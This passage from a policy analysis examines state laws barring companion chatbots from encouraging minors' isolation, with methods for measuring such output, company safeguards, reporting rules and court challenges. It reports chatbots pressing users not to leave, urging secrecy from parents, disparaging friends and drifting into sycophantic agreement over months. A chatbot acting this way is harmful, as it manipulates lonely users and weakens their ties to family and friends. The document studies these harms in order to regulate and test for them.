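The states treat role-play with minors differently. Washington exempts a video game character only if it sticks to the game and can't discuss subjects such as mental health. New York's text covers any output suggesting that the chatbot is a real or fictional character who is human, alive, or experiences human emotions. That would make it hard to offer teenagers a chatbot that plays a jealous boyfriend, or one that plays Abraham Lincoln for a history lesson.

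New York's text could even rule out a useful way to reduce isolation. The fifteen-year-old might want to rehearse the conversation with her mother and ask the chatbot to play her. That would mean presenting itself as a human character, which the text appears to forbid. The operator could avoid this and still give the girl much the same practice by having the chatbot describe how her mother might respond ("She might say she's too tired to talk tonight. What would you say then?").

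### What the companies have changed

OpenAI has described its changes in more detail than most operators. Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports that the company barred ChatGPT from using terms of endearment with teenagers and made break reminders more frequent. The changes address emotional overreliance, which chief executive Sam Altman has called a "really common thing" among young people, according to Fortune.

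There is little evidence so far that these changes work. OpenAI has begun to publish tests of how its models respond to under-18s, but the areas it names are self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and sexual content, not dependence or isolation. After OpenAI introduced parental controls in 2025, Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT "High Risk" overall for teenagers and "Unacceptable Risk" for mental health support. Torney and Radesky had not yet tested the new version when it launched.

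Character.AI made the most drastic change in November 2025, when it stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters. This avoids most of the design problems above for any child the company correctly identifies as under 18. On 12 October 2026 the company filed for bankruptcy protection so that it could be sold. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said that it would wind the platform down if it found no suitable buyer. The statement doesn't separate the cost of losing teenage users from that of the lawsuits, so it is weak evidence that a companion app can't survive without minors.

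Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026 while it built a version with parental controls, but left its general assistant available to them. *Meta Forced to Make Massive Changes Limiting How Minors Can Use Instagram* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in August the company agreed to sweeping changes to protect minors on Instagram and Facebook. Suspending the characters deals with the most obvious companions, but people also become attached to general assistants, so Meta would still have to train its assistant not to take a child's side against her family.

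Anthropic and the maker of Replika have both restricted their apps to adults, so the protections for minors matter to them mainly when a child gets past the age check. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, addresses dependence for users of any age. It allows Claude to give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. This approach is close to the best replies in the table, and it would apply to the lonely widower whom most of the state laws leave out. In De Freitas's audit, Replika's goodbyes often pressed users to stay, and changing them is the company's most obvious remaining task. Since its users are meant to be adults, most of the new laws wouldn't require it to change the goodbyes.

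## How can encouragement of isolation be tested for and counted?

Operators need a number to tell whether retraining a model and rewriting its goodbyes worked, and regulators need one so they don't have to take the operator's word. It could be the share of conversations in which the chatbot encourages a user to withdraw from people. No operator seems to publish that number yet. Most existing tools measure something close to it, such as how warmly a chatbot talks or how attached its users become.

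### What a complete test would involve

The tester first has to define isolating output precisely enough that two strangers would classify the same replies the same way. Along with the definition, graders need examples of replies that count as isolating and replies that don't. They should also count each type of message in Colorado's draft rules separately, such as encouragement to withdraw and requests for secrecy, because a single total would not show if a model stopped asking for secrecy and started disparaging a child's friends.

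Testers can't expose real children to possibly harmful replies, so a second language model has to play the user. It might play the fifteen-year-old who has fallen out with her best friend, or a boy who says he has stopped having lunch with his classmates. Some of the simulated users should ask the chatbot to play a character. Others, as in the training examples, should have a good reason to avoid someone, such as a violent stepfather. Simulated teenagers may write more coherently and give in more easily than real ones, so basing them on conversations that real users have donated would help.

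Each conversation should run for dozens of exchanges, spread over several sessions if the product stores information from earlier ones. The tester should also use the product as a child would get it, including the system prompt, the age settings and any filter on the output. A test of the model alone could miss a "devoted girlfriend" instruction that the operator added.

Graders then read each conversation and mark the replies that encourage isolation. People are too slow to read thousands of long conversations, so a language model would grade them all and people would grade a sample to check the model's grades.

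The result is a rate with a margin of error. If 12 of 3,000 simulated conversations contained an isolating reply, the operator would report 0.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2% to 0.7%.

### Whether graders agree

If graders disagree about which replies are isolating, the measured rate of isolating replies depends mostly on who did the grading. The percentage of replies on which two graders agree is a misleading check when the behaviour is rare. If 1% of replies are isolating, a grader who never marks a reply as isolating would still agree with a perfect grader 99% of the time.

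Researchers therefore use measures that correct for chance, such as Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. The lazy grader would score about 0.

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent example of this kind of grading. Between three and five people coded each of 114 conversations donated by adult users of Character.AI and Replika. They looked for 14 user behaviours that might indicate emotional overreliance, and for 35 kinds of harm. The median agreement between coders (alpha) was 0.76 across the 36 codes for which the researchers could calculate it, which is respectable for judgements this subjective.

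The reported median raw agreement of 76.5% can't come from the same set of decisions as the alpha of 0.76, because for a yes-or-no code that alpha requires raw agreement of at least 88%. The lower figure was presumably calculated only on turns that at least one coder had marked.

Graders would probably disagree about whether borderline replies such as "I'm glad you're here" encourage isolation. In 2025, OpenAI asked clinicians to grade replies to users in distress, and the clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. If an operator reports a rate of isolating replies without saying how often its graders agreed, readers can't tell whether a fall from 0.4% to 0.3% is an improvement or the result of a change of graders.

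### Benchmarks for companionship and retention

Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025), at the AI company Hugging Face, built a companionship benchmark called *INTIMA*, a fixed set of 368 prompts for comparing models. The prompts cover 31 behaviours that users describe in posts about their relationships with chatbots. Graders label each reply as reinforcing companionship, maintaining a boundary or neither. All four models in the original test reinforced companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries.

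This is relevant to emotional dependence, but the headline result combines many kinds of friendly reply, so a chatbot could score badly for claiming to have feelings even if it had also told the user to ring a friend.

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests for six kinds of manipulative design, including "user retention", which mainly covers attempts to foster a sense of friendship with the user. One of the 14 models tested, a version of Meta's Llama 3, did this in 97% of the user-retention tests. The models date from around 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about the chatbots people use now. The category also counts "I'd love to be your friend" as a failure whether or not the chatbot discourages other friendships, which limits its use as a test for encouragement of isolation.

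Both benchmarks use single prompts. The farewell audit by De Freitas's team was closer to real use, because each goodbye followed a short conversation. It measured retention directly, but a companion would have passed if it let users leave at once, even if it told them every evening that their friends were jealous of them.

### What the companies estimate

OpenAI and Anthropic can study far more real conversations than outsiders can. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week and 0.03% of messages showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people.

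OpenAI's definition of unhealthy reliance includes attachment at the expense of real relationships, which makes it one of the few company measures to include isolation. In OpenAI's test on difficult conversations about emotional reliance, an updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 97% of them, compared with 50% for the previous version. The improvement is large, but OpenAI wrote the standard, chose the conversations and did the grading. A reply can also fail for reasons other than encouraging isolation, so the 3% failure rate isn't an estimate of how often the model encourages it.

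Anthropic's *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025) classified conversations by topic. About 2.9% were emotional, and companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%. These figures indicate how often isolation could become an issue, but they do not measure how Claude responded.

A later Anthropic study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to measuring the chatbot's effect on people. It used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations for interactions that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, and found severe potential to distort beliefs in about one conversation in 1,300. A chatbot that confirms a daughter's claim that her mother never listens might be included, but so would one that confirms a conspiracy theory, so the figure isn't a count of encouragement to isolation. Users also tended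 to rate the potentially disempowering conversations more favourably than others, so an operator can't rely on thumbs-up ratings to find its isolating replies, and might even find fewer of them that way than by chance.

### The November 2026 taxonomy

Nguyen and colleagues' taxonomy separates what users do from what happens to them as a result. It classes relying on a chatbot for comfort as a behaviour and losing touch with a friend as a harm, and coders could mark either without the other. The team based the behaviours on 44 earlier studies and the harms on 69.

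At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but in only 9.8% of users' turns. A company could choose whichever figure suited it, so any report needs to specify whether it counts conversations or turns. Five conversations contained 61% of the turns that coders marked.

The 63.2% figure is not cause for much alarm, because the most widespread behaviour was treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, which included one user's request for a story about its "life as a spy". Behaviours closer to isolation were much rarer. In five conversations, users claimed that only the chatbot could meet their needs, and in five they said that they had no need to talk to other people. Harms of any kind appeared in 10.5% of conversations. Coders recorded one divorce and one case in which the chatbot displaced a relationship.

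Those counts may be low partly because transcripts don't capture all isolation. A man who stops ringing his brother, for example, is unlikely to tell his chatbot. The researchers also left out 41 conversations that consisted only of role-play, since a character's words don't necessarily reflect the user's feelings. That makes sense for studying users, but a test of chatbots should include role-play.

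The researchers then tried to automate the coding with three openly available language models, Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7. They gave the models each turn with up to five turns on either side. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one set-up met their standard. They scored detectors with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged turns that actually show the behaviour with the share of turns showing the behaviour that the detector flags. The best detector of claims that only the chatbot could meet the user's needs scored 0.96, though on only 16 examples from five conversations.

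No detector, in any set-up, found any of the five examples of users saying they had no need to talk to other people. This is the behaviour most relevant to isolation. With so few examples, it is hard to know whether it is inherently difficult to detect or whether the models needed better instructions.

The detector looks for 14 behaviours, all of them the user's. It would count a girl who writes "I don't need anyone but you" even if the chatbot replied by asking about her friends, and it would miss a chatbot that told her to drop her friends unless her own messages showed one of the behaviours. The laws restrict the chatbot's side of the conversation, so to measure compliance the detector would also have to check the chatbot's messages.

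| Tool | What it examines | Length | Does it measure isolation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTIMA | Chatbot's replies to emotional prompts | One message | Only within a broader score for companionship |
| DarkBench (user retention) | Chatbot's attempts to seem like a friend | One message | No |
| Farewell audit by De Freitas's team | Chatbot's replies to a goodbye | Four exchanges, then a goodbye | No, it measures retention |
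| OpenAI's reliance test | Chatbot's replies in difficult conversations | Conversations | Partly, through the definition of unhealthy reliance |
| OpenAI's estimate of attachment | Users' messages | A week of use | Partly, for the same reason |
| Anthropic's disempowerment study | Both sides of real conversations | Whole conversations | No, though some isolating replies would count |
| Taxonomy by Nguyen and colleagues | Users' messages | Whole donated histories | Partly, but only on the user's side |

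### Why most flagged conversations would be false alarms

Suppose an operator builds the missing detector and runs it on a million real conversations, of which 0.1% contain isolating output. The detector has a sensitivity of 95%, so it flags 95% of the isolating conversations, and a specificity of 99%, so it clears 99% of the others.

| | Isolating | Not isolating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
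| Not flagged | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 flagged conversations, or about 9%, encourage isolation. The classifier wrongly flags a small share of harmless conversations, but there are so many of them that the false flags outnumber the correct ones by more than ten to one.

Published scores can hide this problem. Nguyen and colleagues tested their detectors on sets with one real example for every four others, and warn that the results don't apply at natural rates. On a set like that, about 96% of what the classifier in the table flagged would be real. The share would be lower on the million conversations because isolating output would be much rarer, not because the classifier would perform worse.

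The harm from false alarms depends on what the operator does with them. If it only has the model rewrite a flagged reply before the user sees it, a false alarm delays the reply by a second. If it sends an alert to a parent, more than nine in ten alerts will be mistaken, and some will needlessly expose a child's private conversation.

An operator that reported the raw share of flagged conversations would put its rate at 1.1%, about eleven times the true figure. It can correct for this if it knows how accurate the classifier is:

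true rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With the numbers above, this gives (0.01094 − 0.01) ÷ 0.94, or 0.1%, which is the true rate. But if the specificity were actually 98.9% and the operator assumed 99%, the formula would give about 0.2%, twice the true rate. Few operators could measure specificity precisely enough to avoid this error for something as debatable as encouragement.

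A safer method is to have people read a random sample of the flagged conversations. If they read 1,000 and found 87 that were isolating, the operator could estimate that between 7% and 10.5% of all flagged conversations were too. Isolating conversations the classifier missed are harder to find, because they make up only about one in 20,000 unflagged conversations. The practical way to estimate misses is to run the classifier on isolating conversations with simulated users and count how many it flags, though simulated conversations may be easier to recognise than real ones.

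### What a clean test can prove

Now suppose that an operator runs 3,000 simulated conversations and finds no isolating replies. It is tempting to report a rate of zero. But if the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

If a chatbot doesn't encourage isolation in any of about 3,000 tests, its operator can claim with 95% confidence only that the rate of encouragement is below about 0.1%. A model with a rate of 0.1% would pass all 3,000 tests about one time in twenty. When every test is clean, dividing three by the number of tests gives the approximate upper limit.

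If a chatbot has a million conversations a day with minors, a rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 isolating conversations daily. To show that the rate was below one in a million, the operator would need three million tests with no isolating messages. A single isolating message may be unlawful under New York's law, but no affordable test could show that a model will never write one.

The calculation also assumes that the 3,000 conversations are independent and resemble real ones. If the operator wrote thirty scenarios and ran each a hundred times, it would learn a lot about those scenarios but very little about other situations. A test made up mostly of difficult conversations should produce more failures than ordinary use, and one full of homework questions should produce fewer.

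Detecting that an update has made a model worse takes even more tests. To reliably detect a failure rate doubling from 0.1% to 0.2%, an operator would need about 23,500 conversations with each version. Colorado's draft rules cover whether safeguards still worked after an update, but a test of a few hundred conversations could detect only a drastic change. Operators can learn more from a small test by focusing on hard scenarios, where failures are common enough to compare.

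### Slow drift

A chatbot can isolate someone without writing a single reply that a grader would mark as encouraging isolation. For example, a girl might complain about her friends most evenings for three months, and each time the chatbot says that this sounds painful and that she deserves better. Any one of these replies might be kind, but by the end she has heard a great deal about what her friends did wrong and almost nothing about why they might have done it.

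A test that grades one message at a time would pass every reply. Nguyen and colleagues similarly criticize safety evaluations in general, and argue that operators should respond to recurring patterns instead of single signals.

One way to detect drift is to have a simulated user send the same message, such as "Maya didn't save me a seat today", in the first, twentieth and sixtieth sessions. If the chatbot asks what happened the first time and says "typical Maya" the last time, it has drifted. Graders could also count how often it mentions other people as a possible source of help, and check whether that number falls over time. Neither method requires anyone to decide which single reply was unacceptable.

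The main obstacle to running long simulations is the number of replies they require. A simulation with sixty sessions of twenty exchanges takes 1,200 replies, so 3,000 simulations would take 3.6 million. An operator could reasonably run a few hundred, accept a wide margin of error, and use larger samples only for short tests.

Real conversation histories long enough to study drift are hard to get. In the donated conversations, only 63 people's files had usable dates, and half of those histories covered about two and a half hours or less. A few covered many months. Outside researchers would need more donors with histories that long, or access to the operators' records.

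### Measuring contact with friends

Even a perfect count of messages that encourage isolation wouldn't show whether anyone had become isolated. Under Knox and colleagues' definition, a companion chatbot harms its user if she ends up worse off than she would have been without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. To apply that definition, an operator would have to estimate what her life would otherwise have been like.

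An operator doesn't know whether a user had dinner with her family. It could ask users, with one of the questionnaires from the trials, but those who answer may differ from those who don't. It could infer users' social lives from their messages, but a boy who stops mentioning his friends may have lost them or may just be talking about football. Phone call and location records would be more accurate. They would also reveal children's movements and the names of friends who never agreed to take part.

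Privacy is a problem even for transcripts. Researchers surveyed 303 adults for the donated dataset; 167 agreed to share their conversations, and 37 of those supplied only fragments. People with the most painful conversations may have been the least willing to share them. Nguyen and colleagues ran all their models on their own machines so that no outside company would receive the text, and they lightly reworded the excerpts they published. If an operator linked a teenager's answers about loneliness to what she had written about her parents, the combined record would be much more sensitive than either one alone.

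The law also limits what operators can do with such data. California's SB 1119, as published on GovBuddy, restricts the use of children's personal information to purposes such as providing the service, protecting users' safety and complying with the law. Studying whether a chatbot isolates children could plausibly count as protecting their safety, but a cautious lawyer might advise against it. It would be better for outside researchers to survey volunteers, with their parents' consent where necessary, and report only totals to the operator. The surveys could run every year or two, but operators should test messages with every new model.

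### Risk assessments and audits in California

From 1 July 2027, an operator that lets children use its companion chatbot must assess the risks to them before it releases a new or substantially modified version in California. The assessment must summarise the results of any evaluation of each covered harm, describe the methods, and cite the public benchmarks and research that the operator consulted. An operator that relied only on public benchmarks must explain why.

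That last requirement suits isolation well, because an operator could otherwise run DarkBench, report a good score for user retention and stop there. But the law doesn't say how many tests are enough, and it doesn't cover isolation as a harm in its own right. An operator could evaluate severe psychological harm by testing whether its chatbot encourages suicide, and never count messages that encourage users to avoid their friends. The law also doesn't require the operator to publish the assessment.

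The audits should come closer to testing for encouragement of isolation. An independent auditor must examine whether the operator has followed policies to comply with the law, including its list of forbidden conduct, which covers secrecy and emotional reliance. The audit report must document the testing behind the operator's claim that its safeguards work. The first audit is due by 1 January 2029 or before the operator first releases a chatbot, whichever is later, and further audits are due every two years. An operator also needs an audit before it releases a substantial modification that its own assessment has found to increase the risk to children, which gives it a reason not to look thoroughly for increased risk.

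The operator must send the attorney general a summary within 30 business days of receiving the audit and post a high-level summary online within 90 days. Full reports that reach the attorney general stay confidential. The legislature passed two versions of the audit section with the same dates, and which one applies depends on whether another bill, AB 1405, took effect.

Operators with less than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year are exempt from audits until 2032, though not from risk assessments. The exemption will save small firms considerable expense, but it will probably also cover most specialised companion apps, which did worse than general assistants in the test with simulated adolescents that JCOTS described. The largest companies, which have the most staff working on safety, will get the most outside scrutiny.

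California requires operators to test, by 1 January 2028, whether representative samples of children and parents can find and use the safety features. Operators could also ask these families whether the children see less of their friends, but the law doesn't require it.

The number of affected users may also matter in court, because civil penalties run up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. A rate per message would not be enough to calculate these penalties, since it doesn't show how many children received the isolating messages.

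### Annual reports in Colorado

The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's rules would require an annual report from every operator, including those with fewer than 500,000 monthly users. The first report would be due on 1 July 2027 and would cover calendar year 2027, which will be only half over by then. Later reports would cover the previous year, so the department probably needs to correct the first date or the first period.

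The draft's reporting requirements for suicide and self-harm are quite demanding. Operators would report how many times they referred users to a crisis service, the total number of conversations, and the share of referrals that involved a real risk, which is the same kind of figure as the 9% in the earlier example. For sexual content involving minors, they would report how many complaints they received and confirmed, how many cases they found themselves, and how long complaints took to resolve.

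For dependence and isolation, the draft requires only a general description of the operator's methods, including how they deal with risks that build up over time. That is a good question to ask about drift, but an operator could answer it with two paragraphs that nobody could compare with another company's answer or with its own from the year before.

The Colorado attorney general could fix this without new legislation. According to the Attorney General's Office, the act lets it require any additional metrics needed to determine whether safeguards are effective and reliable. The department held a hearing on its revised draft on 26 October. Crenshaw, for the Chamber of Commerce, wanted the department to calculate what its rules would cost businesses before deciding how much to demand. That request is fair here too, because reading thousands of conversations is expensive.

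In *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Consumer Federation of America* (2026), privacy and consumer groups argued that the public currently has to rely on figures companies choose to report, and that companies may manipulate benchmarks to look safer. They asked for reporting categories to be "as quantitative and consistent as possible" and for the data to be published without any personal information. They were answering a question about suicide protocols, but their argument applies at least as well to isolation, because companies have even more freedom to define it in a way that flatters them.

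### A minimal set of measures

The measures below are the author's proposal, and no state requires them. Each is meant to be one that an operator could collect with existing methods and could not easily improve without improving the chatbot.

| Measure | How the operator would get it | Why it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of simulated long conversations with at least one isolating reply, by type | At least 3,000 conversations before each major release, using the minors' version | Allows comparison between products, and needs no user data |
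| Share of simulated users in danger at home whom the chatbot sends back to the dangerous person or leaves without help | The same test, with separate scenarios | Catches models that avoid isolating replies by always siding with the family |
| Estimated share of minors who received an isolating reply in a month, and the share who received five or more | A classifier on real conversations, with people reading a sample of what it flags | Shows how many children are affected and whether a few get most of the messages |
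| Graders' agreement, and the classifier's sensitivity and specificity | People grading the same conversations independently | Lets readers judge how far to trust the other numbers |
| Complaints about isolating replies, the share confirmed, and the time taken to fix the cause | Reports from users and parents | Finds problems that the test scenarios left out |

Every rate should come with its denominator and a 95% interval. An outside body should write at least half of the test scenarios and keep them secret until the test, because an operator that knows the scenarios can train its model to handle those and few others. The same body should choose which flagged conversations the human readers check.

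These measures leave out contact with friends. An operator required to report that contact every year would have to either collect a great deal of information about children's lives or report something too crude to be useful.

Small operators could start with the two simulated tests and the complaints. A firm with three employees can't hire a team to read teenagers' conversations, and most parents wouldn't want it to. But it can use a language model to simulate a few thousand lonely teenagers, then have someone read the chatbot's worst replies before any child uses the product.

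## Would the duty hold up in court?

An attorney general with a transcript of a chatbot telling a child to hide something from her mother could probably prove a breach in most of these states. A family seeking damages would have a harder case because it would also have to prove that the breach caused serious harm. Both cases could fail if a court decided that the ban violates the First Amendment's free speech protections. The provisions on isolation are especially open to that objection because they restrict what a chatbot may say.

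### What someone has to prove

Suppose the fifteen-year-old's parents find the reply that discouraged her from telling her mother about the quarrel. The table shows what they or the state might have to prove.

| What they must show | Likely evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The law covers the chatbot | What the product can do and how the operator offers it | A general assistant may fall outside a narrow definition |
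| The law protects the user | The operator's age records | The operator may not have known her age |
| The chatbot sent a forbidden message | The transcript | Sympathetic replies are hard to classify |
| The operator's precautions were inadequate (New York's law doesn't mention this) | Test results, complaints and audit documents | The operator holds most of them |
| The breach caused actual harm (private suits in California) | Medical records, messages, and testimony from friends and family | She may already have been lonely |

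In Washington, it can be hard to prove that the operator knew a user was a minor. If a girl tells a general-purpose chatbot that she is in ninth grade, the operator's computers have stored that fact, but the operator can argue that nobody at the company knew it. The state's case would be stronger if the operator's age-estimation system had flagged her as a minor.

New York mostly avoids this problem. Bot Mutiny explains that the law protects users the operator actually knows are minors and anyone whose age it hasn't checked by a permitted method. An operator that never checks ages therefore can't defend itself by saying it didn't know a user was a minor. That defense probably works if a permitted check wrongly identifies a minor as an adult, so a girl who gets past the check may lose the law's protection until the operator learns her real age.

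### What the chat logs can prove

A chatbot's operator may have a timestamped record of every message, whereas a court hearing a dispute over what a salesman said often has only two people's memories. The full log can also help the operator. If OpenAI is right that the Raines quoted selectively from Adam's conversations, the rest of the log is the best way to show it.

California requires operators to keep some of these records for at least three years, but the requirement is tied to self-harm rather than isolation. According to the text on GovBuddy, it begins when the operator responds to a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, or knows from a child's conversations that the child has died or seriously self-harmed. It then covers only conversations that indicate self-harm or a risk of it. An operator could therefore delete an earlier conversation in which the chatbot turned the child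 against her friends, unless the operator already expected a lawsuit or another law required it to keep the record.

The state or the family would need internal test results and complaints to prove that the operator's precautions were inadequate, because a log can't prove that. California's audit rules should eventually help, because they require operators to keep the documents an auditor needs for as long as the chatbot is in use and for five years afterwards.

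### What a court can order

| | California, SB 1119 | New York, S9051B | Washington, HB 2225 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | The attorney general, certain local prosecutors, and a harmed child or the child's parent | The attorney general | The attorney general and private plaintiffs |
| Civil penalties | Up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation, or $15,000 for each intentional one | Up to $25,000 per violation | Set by the state's Consumer Protection Act |
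| Damages for a family | Actual damages; emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress" | No private suits, though the attorney general can seek damages | Limited by the Consumer Protection Act |

New York's law doesn't define what counts as one violation. If a chatbot sent ten isolating messages to each of 1,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $250 million if violations were counted by message and $25 million if they were counted by child. The law bans providing an unsafe feature to a user, which favours counting by child. California's maximum for one violation affecting the same 1,000 children would be $5 million if the operator was negligent and $15 million if it acted intentionally.

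The New York attorney general can also ask a court to stop the conduct, make the operator give up its profits, and order it to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithms trained on that data. Having to retrain a model could be worse for a large company than a fine.

New York's original bill was much better for families than the law that was signed. The New York State Senate's January text would have let anyone injured by a violation sue for actual and punitive damages. If a user harmed themselves after a chatbot encouraged it, the court would also have presumed that the chatbot caused or contributed to the injury, unless the company proved otherwise. The presumption would have helped most in self-harm cases, though a family might have argued that cutting off one's friends is harmful too. The signed law has no private right to sue, and therefore no presumption.

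According to the law firm Hunton (2026), a breach in Washington counts as an unfair or deceptive act under the Consumer Protection Act, which both the attorney general and private plaintiffs can enforce. But private plaintiffs can recover only for injury to their "business or property" under that act, and Washington courts have long held that this excludes emotional distress. A family could probably recover the price of a subscription, but not damages for a daughter's distress.

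Existing law may offer a way around some of these limits. Kentucky has sued Character Technologies over a design that allegedly elicits emotional attachment and over claims that the service was safe for minors. If a company misled parents about safety, the state doesn't have to prove that any particular message was unlawful. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* reports that the state wants a permanent injunction. Florida's attorney general has gone further and asked a court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects Florida's suit to serve as a model for other plaintiffs.

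Families can still sue for negligence or over a defective product, as the Raines did. In *Stealing Hearts, and Data* (2026), a law review article, the retired Texas judge Browning asks whether treating chatbots as products might work better than legislation. Product liability has an advantage in isolation cases because a family could challenge months of flattery without identifying any one message that the law forbids. The family would still have to prove that the flattery caused the harm, which an attorney general seeking only civil penalties doesn't have to do.

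### Proving causation for someone who was already lonely

Civil plaintiffs generally have to show that their version of events is more likely true than not. That is difficult in isolation cases because people who are already lonely are more likely to turn to chatbots.

Suppose that 20 of every 100 lonely teenagers would lose a close friend within a year anyway, and that isolating messages raise this to 30. If one teenager received the messages and lost a friend, and we knew nothing else about her, the probability that the messages made the difference would be about

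(30 − 20) ÷ 30 = 33%.

The plaintiff would lose, even though the messages harmed ten teenagers in every hundred. To win on statistics alone, a plaintiff would have to show that the messages more than doubled the risk. No study has measured how much isolating messages raise the risk, and the average effects of chatbot use on adults look far too small to meet this standard.

A plaintiff can make a stronger case with evidence about her own life. If she wrote that she would tell her mother that evening, then wrote "ok, I won't" straight after the chatbot's reply, the log is good evidence that the reply changed her mind. It is weaker evidence that the chatbot caused a friendship to fade over six months. To show that, she might need her friends' testimony and a record of how often they used to message each other.

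A child's loneliness before she opened the app is not a complete defence, though operators will raise it. Under a long-standing rule of injury law, a defendant must take the victim as it finds her, so a company that makes a lonely child much worse is responsible for the worsening. But she still has to show how much worse the app made her than she would have been anyway.

California law adds two difficulties. The harm must result from the *violation*, which for an isolating message is the failure to take reasonable measures. An operator could therefore argue that even reasonable measures wouldn't have stopped that message. The distress must also be serious, which California courts have generally taken to mean that an ordinary person couldn't cope with it, so a boy who drifts away from two friends and feels somewhat low would probably get nothing.

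### Whether chatbot output is speech

Operators' broadest objection is that chatbot output is speech, so the government can't dictate what it contains without an exceptionally good reason.

Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, issued the best-known ruling on this question in May 2025, in Megan Garcia's suit against Character Technologies. The company had compared its chatbots to media that the First Amendment protects. According to Courthouse News, Conway replied that it had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech."

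Conway said only that she was not prepared to hold "at this stage" that the chatbot's outputs were speech, AM 590 The Answer's *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* reports. She also found that the company could assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's words. Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia, makes the ruling sound broader than it was by summarising it as finding that the outputs are not protected because they lack human intention. The ruling also doesn't bind other courts, because Conway is a trial judge.

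Free speech advocates think Conway started from the wrong question. In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) argues that developers make expressive decisions when they train and adjust a model, so its output conveys their expression. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, adds that protecting AI output is better than letting the government decide which outputs to allow.

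The reply is that a model often produces sentences its developer never chose and wouldn't endorse. Tech Justice Law points out that Conway relied on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who doubted whether the First Amendment protects what an algorithm does without human intervention. This argument fits isolating messages quite well, because no operator defends "she doesn't need to know what we talk about" as something it wants to tell children.

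Courts will probably still give chatbots some free-speech protection, if only for their users' sake. People ask chatbots about religion and elections, and few judges would want a state to control the answers. The issue was still in dispute in October 2026, when a widow suing OpenAI over a mass shooting at Florida State University argued that the First Amendment didn't protect the company (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The states would be wise to prepare for a court that treats messages encouraging isolation as speech.

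### Whether the bans regulate content or design

If chatbot output is speech, a law's chance of surviving in court depends heavily on whether it regulates content. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to content rules, which requires the state to have a compelling interest and to restrict no more speech than necessary. Most laws subjected to this test fail it. Rules that apply regardless of what the speaker says usually face an easier test.

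New York could use its label "design feature" to argue that it is regulating a defective product rather than an opinion. The label is unlikely to settle the matter, because a court has to read a message to decide whether it encourages a child to withdraw from her friends. A challenger could also argue that the ban favours one point of view, since it restricts encouragement to stay away from people but not encouragement to see them. For example, a chatbot that told a seventeen-year-old to spend a quiet summer alone writing his novel might break the law, although a teacher could give him the same advice.

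In July, NetChoice (2026), a trade association for internet companies, told Colorado's attorney general that the state's standard on emotional dependence was "blatantly content-based". It made a similar argument in a complaint against South Carolina's law on online services, which requires "reasonable care" to prevent harms such as compulsive use and severe emotional distress. NetChoice (2026) argues there that speech doesn't lose its protection by being described as a tort (a civil wrong). The same argument could apply equally to a duty to take "reasonable measures".

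But the states can also quote NetChoice, an operators' group. It urged Colorado to draw lines based on conduct, and said that outputs discouraging a minor's real-world relationships are "categorically different" from ordinary personalisation. NetChoice was proposing a narrower interpretation, not conceding that the law is constitutional, but it did publicly describe isolating messages as something a regulator can separate from normal service.

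The states have a stronger argument when the messages are false. The First Amendment gives little protection to misleading claims made to sell a product, and "I understand you better than anyone" from a companion app with a paid tier looks rather like one. The argument doesn't apply to "You should spend less time with Maya," because that is advice rather than a factual claim.

California's time limits and its rule that memory be off by default are easier to defend because they apply regardless of what the chatbot is discussing. A company could still object that these rules limit how much lawful speech a child can hear. SB 1119 lets a court strike down one provision and leave the rest in force, so California could keep its two-hour limit even if it lost its list of forbidden messages.

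### What the Supreme Court's cases on minors imply

Operators will rely on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. The Court held that video games are speech and that states can't create new categories of forbidden speech just for children. It also rejected California's evidence. The studies mostly found correlations between violent games and aggression, and the effects were small.

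The long-term studies of chatbot users have some of the same weaknesses as the evidence California offered in *Brown*. The randomised experiments on sycophancy are better than that evidence, but they measured adults' intentions, and a court could reasonably ask whether the chatbots affected anyone's friendships.

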